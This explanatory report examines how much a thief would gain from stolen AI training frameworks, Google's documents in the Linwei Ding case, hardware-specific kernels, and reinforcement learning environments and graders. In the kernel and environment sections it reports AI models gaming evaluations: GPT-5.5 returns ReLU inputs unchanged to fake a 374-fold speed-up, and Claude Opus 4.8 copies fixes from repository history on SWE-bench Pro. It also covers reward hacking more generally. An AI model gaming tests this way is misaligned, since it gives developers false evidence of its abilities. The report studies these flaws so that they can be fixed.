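Choosing how to lay out a model across chips can change the model itself. Meta built Llama 3 with 126 layers instead of 128, removing one each from the first and last pipeline stages because those stages had other work. For a later phase of training on sequences of 131,072 tokens, it also split each sequence over 16 groups of chips and cut the number of copies of the model from 128 to 8.

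Someone who stole the framework would find the chosen layout in a configuration file, but it would save them little work unless their cluster was similar. With 2,000 chips or a slower network, they would have to search for a new layout, and tools for predicting speed would help more than Meta's final numbers. Public software such as Megatron-LM and OLMo-core covers the basic methods, so a framework for NVIDIA chips would be worth stealing mainly for its tuning and its ability to keep very large runs going.

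### Failures and checkpoints

Every chip in a large run regularly needs results from others, so one failed chip can stop the whole run. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, about one every 3.1 hours. It attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

The software usually detects a failure when a chip reports an error or an exchange of data takes too long. It must then find the faulty machine, which can be difficult because thousands of healthy chips are also waiting. Logs of the last operation each chip completed help narrow the search. Slow chips are harder to find than dead ones because they delay the whole run without causing an error. Once the software has replaced the machine, it loads the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, and resumes from the place in the data where the checkpoint was saved.

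A checkpoint includes the weights and the averages of past gradients, which for Llama 3 would come to about 5 terabytes at three 32-bit numbers per parameter. Saving too often wastes time, but saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. The Young-Daly formula, named after John Young and John Daly, balances the two. Let C be the time training stops for a save, M the mean time between failures, and T the time between saves. Saving takes up a share C/T of the time. A failure destroys half an interval's work on average, so repeated work takes up T/(2M). The total is smallest when these two shares are equal, which gives

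T = √(2CM)

For Llama 3, the mean time between failures, M, was about 186 minutes. If each save stopped training for one minute, the best interval between saves would be about 19 minutes. The table compares this interval with those for a ten-second save and for a cluster of 100,000 chips that each fail as often as Meta's did.

| | 16,384 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time between failures | 186 minutes | 30 minutes |
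| Best interval with one-minute saves | 19 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Time lost to saving and repeated work | 10% | 26% |
| Best interval with ten-second saves | 8 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Time lost to saving and repeated work | 4% | 10% |

These figures leave out the time needed to restart. Meta reported that over 90% of the elapsed time, including restarts, went to useful training, so its saves probably stopped the chips for less than a minute. A common way to shorten this pause is to copy the state quickly into the servers' ordinary memory and write it to storage while training continues. On the larger cluster, cutting the pause from a minute to ten seconds would recover about 16% of the computing time. Code that does this reliably could be very useful to a thief with a very large cluster, but of little use to someone with a few hundred chips.

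### What the code keeps and what the staff remember

Engineers can build their operating experience into code. When Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 chips in 2021 and 2022, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in about two months. When it trained the later Llama 3 on about 16 times as many chips, it needed significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days. The two counts may use different definitions, and the hardware was different, but the drop is large enough to suggest that software had taken over much of the work of on-call engineers.

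That experience is now written into time limits, tests for suspect machines, restart scripts, and rules about which errors mean a machine needs replacing. Anyone who copies the orchestration software gets these rules. Many would help another owner of the same chips, because the same parts tend to fail in the same ways. Rules about a particular network would be less useful.

The staff on call still have to deal with new faults. If the training loss jumps, they need to decide whether a chip is returning wrong numbers, the data is bad or the learning rate is too high, and whether to go back to an earlier checkpoint. They also know how conditions in their building affect training. Meta's engineers noticed that training speed varied by 1% to 2% over the day and attributed it to midday heat. An engineer who did not know this might spend hours looking for a bug. A company could write the explanation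 down, but a thief would also have to recognise when it applied to his own cluster.

### The documents Linwei Ding took from Google

Google's systems are harder to replace with public software because many depend on hardware that Google designs. This hardware includes tensor processing units (TPUs), which are AI chips, and a SmartNIC, a network card that takes over work from a server's main processor. Google also buys graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip NVIDIA sells, and puts them in machines of its own design. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, worked on the software that made these GPUs run efficiently.

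The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes how Ding copied material from Google's internal files into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop. He converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that prosecutors later counted 1,255 documents, with an estimated 14,000 pages. They charged him over 105 of these, sorted into seven categories of trade secrets.

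| Subject of the documents | What they described | What a builder would still need |
|---|---|---|
| TPU hardware (two categories) | Instruction sets, specifications, and the design and performance of chips and machines | Chip designers, a manufacturer, and years of testing |
| TPU software | How to manage a chip, connect chips and assign groups of them to jobs | TPUs or a similar chip, and the programs themselves |
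| GPU machines | Design, performance and operation | GPUs, and a company to build the machines |
| GPU software | How to connect GPUs and assign groups of them to jobs | GPUs, a suitable network, and the programs themselves |
| SmartNIC (two categories) | The design of its special chip component and its networking software | A manufacturer, or a different card and adapted software |

The first two columns follow the indictment, and the third is an inference from them. None of the prosecutors' seven descriptions mentions source code. Ding would have learned from his files how the systems worked and perhaps why, but his engineers would still have had to write most of the programs. Even Group B in Naur's compiler example had more material than Ding's engineers would have had.

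Ding planned to use his knowledge of Google's systems in China. In June 2022 the head of Rongshu, a Beijing company working on software to speed up machine learning on GPUs, offered him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build a cluster management system for training large models. Google's equivalent, which prosecutors called the "brain" of its supercomputing data centres, assigns jobs to machines. In one document, Zhisuan cited its team's experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and wrote that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", then develop a version suited to China. Ding told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

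Google's software logged file transfers, but the company did not find the uploads for over a year. In December 2023, it noticed that Ding had uploaded more files from China to a second account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads or his companies. Later that month, after he had resigned, Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building while he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

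### The verdict and the appeals

On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for each category. Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or an entity it controls. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* cites trial evidence that Ding had applied to a Shanghai talent programme and intended to help two state-controlled entities build an AI supercomputer and develop custom chips.

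Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the seven espionage convictions on 20 August, but the theft convictions stood. He found that the evidence about the Chinese government, most of which dated from late 2023, did not prove what Ding had intended when he took the files between May 2022 and April 2023. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reported that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. It gave the fine as $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gave it as $2,500.

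The Justice Department has appealed to reinstate the espionage convictions, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding has appealed his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus.

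### What the designs were worth without Google's machines

Prosecutors told the jury that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, which had taken Google more than ten years and millions of dollars. The defence replied that more than 160,000 people could open many of the 105 documents and that some of the information was already public in patents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The jury found that Google had trade secrets in all seven categories. But a document can be a trade secret without containing enough information to build anything, and the prosecutors' estimate covers what Google spent, which may be very different from what another builder would save.

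The GPU software designs would probably have been the most useful to a small company, because it could buy GPUs and apply at least the designs' general methods to them. A design for sharing chips among jobs might still be useful on another network, although the developers would have to retune it and work around any features specific to Google's machines. The TPU designs would be more useful to a company that already makes AI chips, since a description of TPU software has little practical use without a chip to run it on. That company could study how Google had balanced memory, computation and the links between chips, and perhaps avoid some unsuccessful designs.

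There is no good public evidence that anyone built a product from the documents. Ding's lawyers said he never used, transferred or tried to sell them. In asking for a light sentence, they also cited a finding by Chhabria, the judge who heard the evidence, that Ding had not used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his company off the ground (MLex, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*, 2026).

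A later report is weak evidence to the contrary. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* describes Zhisuan as having developed a software platform to help train AI models. The article does not report whether the platform worked or whether anyone used Google's documents to make it, and the indictment describes only a proposal to develop one. The State Department said that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in, "or benefitted from", significant theft of trade secrets. A company could meet that description without building anything, for example by using knowledge of Google's systems to attract investors. Prosecutors alleged that Ding had signed away 7% of Zhisuan to a MiraclePlus affiliate in return for capital, but MiraclePlus denies investing.

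Ding's failure to build a product doesn't show that the designs were worthless. He had the documents and over four years of experience at Google, so a lack of basic understanding probably wasn't the only reason he failed. He was also still a Google employee for almost the entire period, his company was young, and the FBI seized his devices within weeks of his resignation. An established chip maker with the same files, its own engineers and several years would have had a much better chance of using them.

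## Kernels and dependence on particular chips

A thief who copies a training framework also needs kernels that suit his chips. A kernel's speed depends on low-level details of the hardware, and chip makers change many of these with every generation. A thief whose chips differ from the victim's may therefore have to rewrite the kernels, even if the higher-level code still works.

### Why a kernel has to fit the chip

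*FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) describes the memory of NVIDIA's A100, a chip from 2020. The chip has 40 to 80 gigabytes of main memory, which can move up to 2 terabytes a second. Each of its 108 processors also has 192 kilobytes of its own memory, and together these small memories are about ten times as fast. The chip can do arithmetic much faster than it can fetch numbers from main memory, so a good kernel loads a block of data that fits into the small memory and does as much work on it as possible before writing anything back.

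Attention, in which a language model compares each token with the others, shows why this is difficult. A text of 8,192 tokens produces a table of 8,192 × 8,192 scores, which takes 134 megabytes at two bytes per score, and a model computes many such tables. A simple program writes the table to main memory, reads it back to turn the scores into weights, and writes the weights to memory again. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues released in 2022, computes attention without ever storing the whole table.

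To turn a score s into a weight, the program divides eˢ by the sum of eˢ over the whole row, which seems to require having the whole row at once. FlashAttention instead goes through the row in blocks and keeps the largest score so far, m, and a running sum, ℓ. After each block it updates them:

m_new = max(m_old, largest score in the block)

ℓ_new = e^(m_old − m_new) × ℓ_old + Σ e^(s − m_new)

It multiplies the partial output by the same factor, e^(m_old − m_new). For example, if the largest score was 2 and the next block's largest is 5, everything added so far shrinks to about 5% of its size. Dividing by ℓ at the end gives the exact answer.

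The best block size depends on the chip, and engineers usually find it by measurement. Larger blocks make better use of each fetch, but they take up space that the kernel could use to prepare the next step. According to *Sim-FA* (2026), FlashAttention-3's developers chose their block sizes by timing different options. Anyone who copies the kernel also gets the sizes they chose.

Number formats add further constraints. NVIDIA's Hopper generation introduced fast arithmetic on 8-bit floating-point numbers, and Blackwell added 4-bit ones. The hardware accepts these numbers only in certain arrangements. On Blackwell, for example, small groups of numbers share a scale factor, and each group must lie along the direction in which the chip adds up products. Training uses each matrix in attention twice, summing along a different direction each time, so a simple kernel would need two converted copies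 of each matrix. *FLAMIA* (2026) avoids the second copy by sharing one scale factor across 32 consecutive tokens. An engineer would have trouble guessing this technique from a description of the model.

### Three rewrites of FlashAttention

The first FlashAttention reached 25% to 40% of the A100's theoretical peak speed. Dao roughly doubled this on the same chip through better programming alone. The A100 can do 312 trillion matrix operations a second but only 19.5 trillion of other kinds, so he removed some of the other operations. He also spread the work on long texts over more of the chip's processors.

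On the H100, a Hopper chip, Dao's version reached only 35% of peak speed, while good matrix multiplication kernels reached 80% to 90%. The H100 can copy data and multiply matrices in the background while other units work, but Dao's version didn't use this ability. In *FlashAttention-3*, Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024) had some groups of threads only fetch data. Other groups took turns, so that one computed exponentials while another multiplied matrices. Taking turns raised the speed in one test from 570 trillion operations a second to between 620 and 640 trillion. The finished kernel reached up to 740 trillion, or 75% of peak.

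That kernel does not run on the B200, a Blackwell chip, because NVIDIA replaced the matrix instruction it relies on. The B200 also has a different balance of strengths. A block of 128 × 128 scores, with 128 numbers per token, needs 4 × 128³ matrix operations and 128² exponentials.

| Work on one block, per processor | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix operations per clock cycle | 4,096 | 8,192 |
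| Cycles for the matrix operations | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Exponentials per clock cycle | 16 | 16 |
| Cycles for the exponentials | 1,024 | 1,024 |

On the H100, a kernel could compute the exponentials during the matrix work without adding time, but on the B200 the two take equally long. In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) therefore computed 10% to 25% of the exponentials with a polynomial on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, a share they found by experiment. That share may already need changing for the B300, a later Blackwell chip that computes exponentials twice as fast.

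| Version | Chip | Share of peak before the rewrite | Share of peak after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | A100 | 25–40% | 50–73% |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | H100 | 35% | Up to 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | B200 | Previous version does not run | Up to 71% |

The developers measured these figures themselves, and the figures cover only attention. If attention takes a fifth of the training time, doubling its speed saves a tenth of the total.

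A lead in kernel performance can also be short. Zadouri and colleagues report that FlashAttention-4 was up to 1.3 times as fast as NVIDIA's own library, cuDNN, but that newer releases of cuDNN adopted many of their techniques and caught up. A later kernel from Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), described in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, outperformed FlashAttention-4 by an average of 7.3% on the B200.

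FlashAttention is open source, so a thief would gain more from a company's kernels for an unpublished model design. Researchers can try out new kinds of attention with a tool called FlexAttention, but *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4*, a post by PyTorch's developers, reports that the tool's older version ran at only about 60% of FlashAttention-3's speed on Hopper chips. Experts then had to rewrite the successful designs by hand, and a competitor cannot download such a rewrite if the company has kept the design secret.

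### Where code stops being portable

Most researchers describe a model in PyTorch or Google's JAX and leave the kernels to other software. A compiler translates the description into instructions for the chip. JAX uses XLA, which can produce code for GPUs and Google's TPUs. Below the compilers are NVIDIA's CUDA platform and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, each with its own libraries of ready-made kernels.

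| Layer | Examples | On another maker's chip |
|---|---|---|
| Model code | PyTorch, JAX | Mostly works, if the library supports the chip |
| Compiler | XLA, PyTorch's compiler | Works where somebody has written a version for the chip |
| Portable kernel language | Triton, TileLang | Often runs, but may be slow until engineers rework it |
| Chip-specific kernels | CUDA C++, CuTe-DSL | Engineers must rewrite them |
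| The maker's libraries | cuBLAS, cuDNN | Engineers must switch to the other maker's libraries |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | Basic operations have equivalents, but the tuning does not carry over |

CUDA code written for NVIDIA chips therefore doesn't run on a TPU or an Ascend, Huawei's AI chip. Code written one layer higher, in a language such as Triton, can support more hardware but is often slower. PyTorch's developers had a Triton attention kernel that supported a much wider range of hardware, but they couldn't express the fast design for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in Triton. Switching to FlashAttention-4 made the forward calculation 1.6 to 3.2 times as fast for standard attention patterns. Stashuk and colleagues did reach top speed with Triton, but they used an extended version that gives programmers more control over the hardware.

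JAX code for TPUs can move to NVIDIA chips through XLA, but any kernels hand-written for the TPU have to be replaced. Even chips of the same generation can need different kernels. *MpFA* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's consumer Blackwell chips lack the special memory and matrix instructions of the data-centre version, so each needs its own attention kernels.

### Moving training to Huawei's Ascend chips

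Huawei has published two reports on training large models with its own Ascend chips. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a 135-billion-parameter model trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model trained on about 6,000 chips at 30% of their peak speed. Meta reached 41% with Llama 3, but mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently. Huawei also used simulations to choose a model design that suited its chips, whereas someone moving an existing model to new chips cannot freely change its design.

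DeepSeek reportedly had a much harder time with Huawei's Ascend chips, which Chinese officials encouraged it to use after it released its R1 model in January 2025. According to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025), three people told the Financial Times that the company ran into persistent technical problems while training its next model, R2, and went back to NVIDIA chips for training. It kept Huawei's chips for serving (inference). The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* adds that the team could not complete a successful training run even with Huawei engineers on site. A forum summary of the same report, SemiWiki's *Difficulties training the start-up’s latest model with Huawei’s Ascend chips*, mentions unstable chips, slow links between them and weaker software.

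If this is accurate, it suggests that a thief could struggle to run stolen code on different chips, since DeepSeek failed at first even with its own codebase, the people who wrote it and help from the chip maker. But the sources were anonymous, and the cause may have been faulty hardware rather than code that is hard to port. The Pangu reports are consistent with this account, because Huawei was writing software for its own chips.

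The evidence from 2026 is stronger for inference than for training.

| Date | What reportedly ran on Ascend chips | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Part of the training of DeepSeek V4 | Huawei |
| June 2026 | Post-training of DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on 1,000 chips | The Shenzhen government |
| November 2026 | A plan to train DeepSeek V5 | Unnamed industry sources |
| December 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, answering users | DeepSeek, which published the code |

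The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* reported Huawei's statement about V4 and noted that DeepSeek has acknowledged using NVIDIA chips. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reported the June claim, which covers only post-training. Feng (2026), covering the same event in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote that Chinese chip makers were still struggling with training. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes only an intention for V5, which it attributes to the newspaper STAR Market Daily.

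Outsiders can check the software more easily. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released versions for Huawei's Ascend chips of several of its main libraries, including DeepGEMM for matrix multiplication and DeepEP for communication between chips. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes TileLang, a language for writing kernels, as the link between the two companies' work. Shan and Patel consider Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. Their own tests on an Ascend 950PR measured features such as memory latency and do not confirm that anyone has trained a large model on the chip.

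Shan and Patel also found that Huawei makes many variants of this chip, with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory. A kernel tuned for one variant may need new block sizes on another.

In December DeepSeek published the program it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) gives the company's figures for a two-hour period, when the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second. Most of the input was already cached, which shortens the wait. The code also supports NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, so one serving system can run on both makers' chips if someone has written kernels for each.

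About 20 months passed between R1 and the September release. DeepSeek was also building new models during that time and Huawei was changing its chips, so the gap doesn't measure porting time alone. It still suggests that a capable company needs far longer than the few weeks a simple translation might take. However, anyone with Ascend chips can now start from DeepSeek's public versions, which cover some of the operations a stolen codebase would need.

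### Kernels written by AI

Language models might remove this obstacle by writing the missing kernels. The best-known test of this ability is *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which has 250 tasks. In 100 tasks the model must speed up a single operation, in another 100 a short sequence of operations, and in the last 50 a complete neural network. The model gets a working PyTorch program and writes a replacement. The benchmark compares the two programs' outputs on five random inputs and then times them. Its main score, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the new program is correct and more than p times as fast as the original.

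In early tests, the best models' kernels beat ordinary PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks on average. When a model could see error messages and timings and try again, its share of fast, correct kernels rose from 12% to 43% on single operations and from 36% to 72% on sequences of operations. Results also varied by chip. DeepSeek R1's kernels for sequences beat PyTorch on 36% of tasks on one NVIDIA chip and 47% on another.

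Later scores were much higher, but part of the rise came from lenient scoring rules. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on NVIDIA's H200 in May 2026. Under the original rules, GPT-5.5's correct kernels averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed. Under stricter rules, their average fell to 0.88, and no model's kernels averaged faster than PyTorch at any difficulty level.

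Most of the drop came from the comparison program. KernelBench had timed PyTorch without a fast mode for matrix multiplication that users can turn on with one line of code, so a model could appear to achieve a large speed-up just by turning that mode on.

The rest came from cheating or careless shortcuts that the tests had missed. All of KernelBench's random inputs were between 0 and 1. One of its tasks is ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised the test's input size and returned the input as it was, which scored a 374-fold speed-up. Zhang and colleagues caught such kernels by also testing inputs that were larger, much smaller or negative.

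Small numerical errors are another weakness. *The FM Agent* (2025) tightened the permitted error from 0.01 to 0.0001 and used many more timing runs because its developers thought the original settings were too loose for real use. A kernel with slightly wrong arithmetic could pass a loose test and still disrupt a training run that repeats the operation millions of times.

The average of 0.88 also understates how useful the models are. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on about half the tasks, and an engineer could time both versions and keep the faster one. PyTorch is also hard to beat because it calls kernels that NVIDIA's experts wrote. GPT-5.5 produced a correct kernel for at least 96% of the tasks at every level, and correctness is the first thing a thief moving to new chips would need, ahead of speed. Zhang and colleagues gave each model five independent attempts without feedback, so agents that can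 measure and revise their work would probably do better, as would newer models.

Neither study tested the most relevant task here, moving a heavily tuned kernel to a TPU or an Ascend. Models have probably been trained on far less code for those chips than on CUDA, which itself made up only 0.073% of one large public collection of code. But a stolen kernel would give a model a worked design to follow and exact outputs to check against. The 2026 results support the narrower conclusion that AI can already supply a large library of correct kernels for common NVIDIA chips, though the few kernels that take up most of the running time may still need an expert.

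### Which thieves chip dependence would hold back

A thief with the same chips can run stolen kernels immediately at full speed, and the block sizes and other measured settings are already right. The chips have to be the exact same model, though, since a B200 kernel may be badly tuned for a B300 and may not run on a consumer card.

Older chips cause more trouble, but mostly by making training slower. Kernels written for Blackwell's new instructions will not run on an A100, but the thief can use the public FlashAttention-2 and run the company's other software on top of it. He does lose the low-precision floating-point formats. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), the 8-bit speed-ups of FlashAttention-3 are unavailable on the A100's generation and earlier. If the stolen recipe trains in 8 or 4 bits, he must switch to 16 bits and check that the other settings still work. At 16 bits,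 a B200 peaks at 2,250 trillion operations a second, so he would need about seven A100s to replace each B200.

A different chip architecture is a serious barrier, at least for a year or two. The thief keeps the model code and the training recipe but has to replace the kernels and retune the communication between chips. The new chips may also round numbers differently enough to make reinforcement learning unstable. A small group would probably have to accept the speed a compiler provides. A large company with kernel engineers and the chip maker's support could do the work, as DeepSeek has done for inference. Each public port reduces the work needed for the next.

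## Reinforcement learning environments, graders and evaluation harnesses

A reinforcement learning environment depends much less on particular chips than a kernel does. It consists of a task, a setting in which a model attempts it, and a grader, all of which can usually run on ordinary servers. A thief could therefore use stolen environments to train almost any model. Developers also need evaluation harnesses to check whether the training worked.

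### One coding environment, from prompt to reward

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment vendors and AI developers for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. In a typical coding environment, the model gets a past version of a software repository with a bug to fix, and the grader runs tests on the result. The public benchmark SWE-bench, as OpenAI describes it, has the same design and takes its bugs from GitHub.

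Suppose an open-source library dropped the last row when exporting a table until its maintainers fixed the bug. A vendor can restore the code from before the fix and build an environment around it.

| Part | In this example | A common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Task text | "Exporting a table loses the last row" | It omits something that the hidden tests require |
| Sandbox | A sealed-off operating system with the old code and the libraries it needs | The repository's history still contains the later repair |
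| Tools | A command line, a file editor and the visible tests | Internet access lets the model look up the answer |
| Hidden tests | One that fails until the export works, and others that must keep passing | They accept an incomplete repair, or insist on one particular function name |
| Grader | A program that runs the tests and returns 1 or 0 | It returns 0 so often that the model has nothing to learn from |

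The model reads the task text, exports a small table to see the bug, and finds the faulty function. It edits two lines, runs the visible tests and submits its work. The grader then adds the hidden tests and runs all the tests. The reward is 1 if the export test now passes and no other test has broken, and 0 otherwise.

GRPO then compares this attempt with others at the same task. DeepSeek used groups of 64 attempts for R1, according to Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. The model learns nothing from a group with no successes, so several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%. Even at 2%, a group of 64 has a 27% chance of having none, so a vendor has to match task difficulty to the buyer's model.

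A small change to the grader can also make a set of tasks much more usable. The vendor Surge AI first rewarded an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, only for meeting all of a task's criteria, and only 16.8% of the training tasks produced any reward in four attempts. When the grader gave partial reward for the fraction of criteria met, the share rose to 82.7%. These are Surge AI's own figures, and they somewhat overstate the benefit, because the model learns as little from a group of attempts that all earn the same partial reward as from a group that all fail.

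### What a repaired grader records

Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. In the export example, the model could search the repository's history for the maintainers' fix and copy it. The developer might prevent this with two lines in the script that builds the sandbox, one to delete everything after the chosen date and one to block internet access. In a paper, the team would probably write only that it had guarded against cheating, but anyone who copies the script gets both lines.

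This loophole made a large difference to scores on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, describes a June 2026 study by the code editor company Cursor. Cursor's researchers found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful answers came from the repository's history or the web. When they sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

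If the model had been unable to solve any of the tasks it had looked up, its score would have fallen to about 32%. It could evidently solve most of them but looked them up when it could. In training, such an environment would have rewarded searching instead of programming. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions.

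Other faults are harder to spot. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Fennelly and colleagues, 2026) introduced the data vendor Mercor's benchmark of tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. In September, Mercor (2026) announced a version that no longer rewards noncommittal answers. A model trained against the old grader could have learned to hedge.

Developers have published these repairs because the benchmarks are public. Private environments presumably contain many more, since one vendor founder told Barber and Denain that checking a grader against reward hacking takes "many many iterations". A competent engineer could probably guess why a script blocks the internet, but would find a reworded marking rubric harder to interpret without the bad answers that prompted the change. Both fixes protect only against tricks that somebody has noticed, and a stronger model may find new ones.

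### What environments cost and who makes them

SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies set up to sell environments. Older data suppliers such as Mercor, Surge AI, Handshake and Turing sell them too. AI developers also build their own, partly to avoid vendors' margins and to keep their training priorities secret. These prices come from Barber and Denain's interviews, except for the figure for website copies, which comes from SemiAnalysis.

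| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Close copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A vendor's contract with a developer | Often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the ordinary price |

Training a model on a task can cost more than buying the task. Mechanize assumes that each attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens. Sixty-four attempts at a task would then cost $480, and repeating them in five training runs would cost $2,400. Mechanize uses this estimate to argue that developers should pay more for good tasks. It sells environments, so it would benefit if they did.

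Total spending is uncertain. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. For comparison, they put OpenAI's projected spending on research computing in 2026 at about $19 billion. Infobae's *Empresas de IA ofrecen hasta USD 2 millones por los correos* (2026) reports that the head of Micro1, another vendor, estimated that buyers spend $40 billion to $50 billion a year on data of all kinds, but that WIRED could not verify this.

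Some of the money now goes toward real companies' records. Mercor's chief executive told WIRED that tasks simulated by experts did not capture the disorder of a real company. Google and Micro1 each bid at least $10 million for the emails, messages and files of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, though the sale is on hold after the flight attendants' union objected.

A rival can buy many environments legally. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that Chinese developers have bought exactly the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because they then know the data is good. An exclusive contract prevents this, but the vendor's staff still remember what went wrong while building the product and can avoid those mistakes for the next customer. Know-how spread similarly between the laser laboratories Collins studied, through people who had already built a laser. Surge AI advertises environments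 "built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work".

The size of this trade is unclear. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that this figure covers all kinds of labelling and that nobody has given a separate figure for environments. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia to win more customers, including Chinese developers. Because so many environments are for sale, a thief would gain most from those that a developer had built itself or bought on exclusive terms.

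### The breach at Mercor

According to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, attackers used a maintainer's credentials in March 2026 to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects applications to AI services. The versions stayed online for about 40 minutes, and Mercor was among the companies affected.

Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor. Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* reports that the group posted samples of internal Slack messages, ticketing information, and videos of contractors interacting with Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not confirm the authenticity or amount of the material. Fortune reported that the attackers might also have accessed customers' datasets and information about confidential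 projects, but nobody has publicly confirmed that they obtained environments or graders.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether its proprietary training data had leaked. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Anthropic was also investigating. Anthropic declined to comment for a Wall Street Journal article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reported that by 23 April Mercor also faced at least seven class-action lawsuits over personal data.

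Mercor recovered quickly from the breach. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reported that the breach had cost Mercor Meta's business, but that Mercor was negotiating to double its valuation and had bought Deeptune, a maker of training environments. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to Báo Mới's *Bộ 3 tỷ phú trẻ nhất thế giới tăng gấp đôi*. Investors' confidence is weak evidence of what the attackers took. Developers remain at risk because one vendor holds material about several competitors' training, so a single intrusion could expose all of them.

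### What a model gains from someone else's environments

Several vendors have published experiments that suggest how much a stolen set of tasks could improve a model. Mercor (2026) trained Qwen3.5-397B on 1,928 tasks written by experts. The model's first-attempt success rate on APEX-Agents, whose 480 tasks Mercor kept out of training, rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. At $200 to $2,000 each, the training tasks would have cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million. Training on all of them once would cost another $0.9 million in computing, by Mechanize's estimate, and a thief would still have to pay that.

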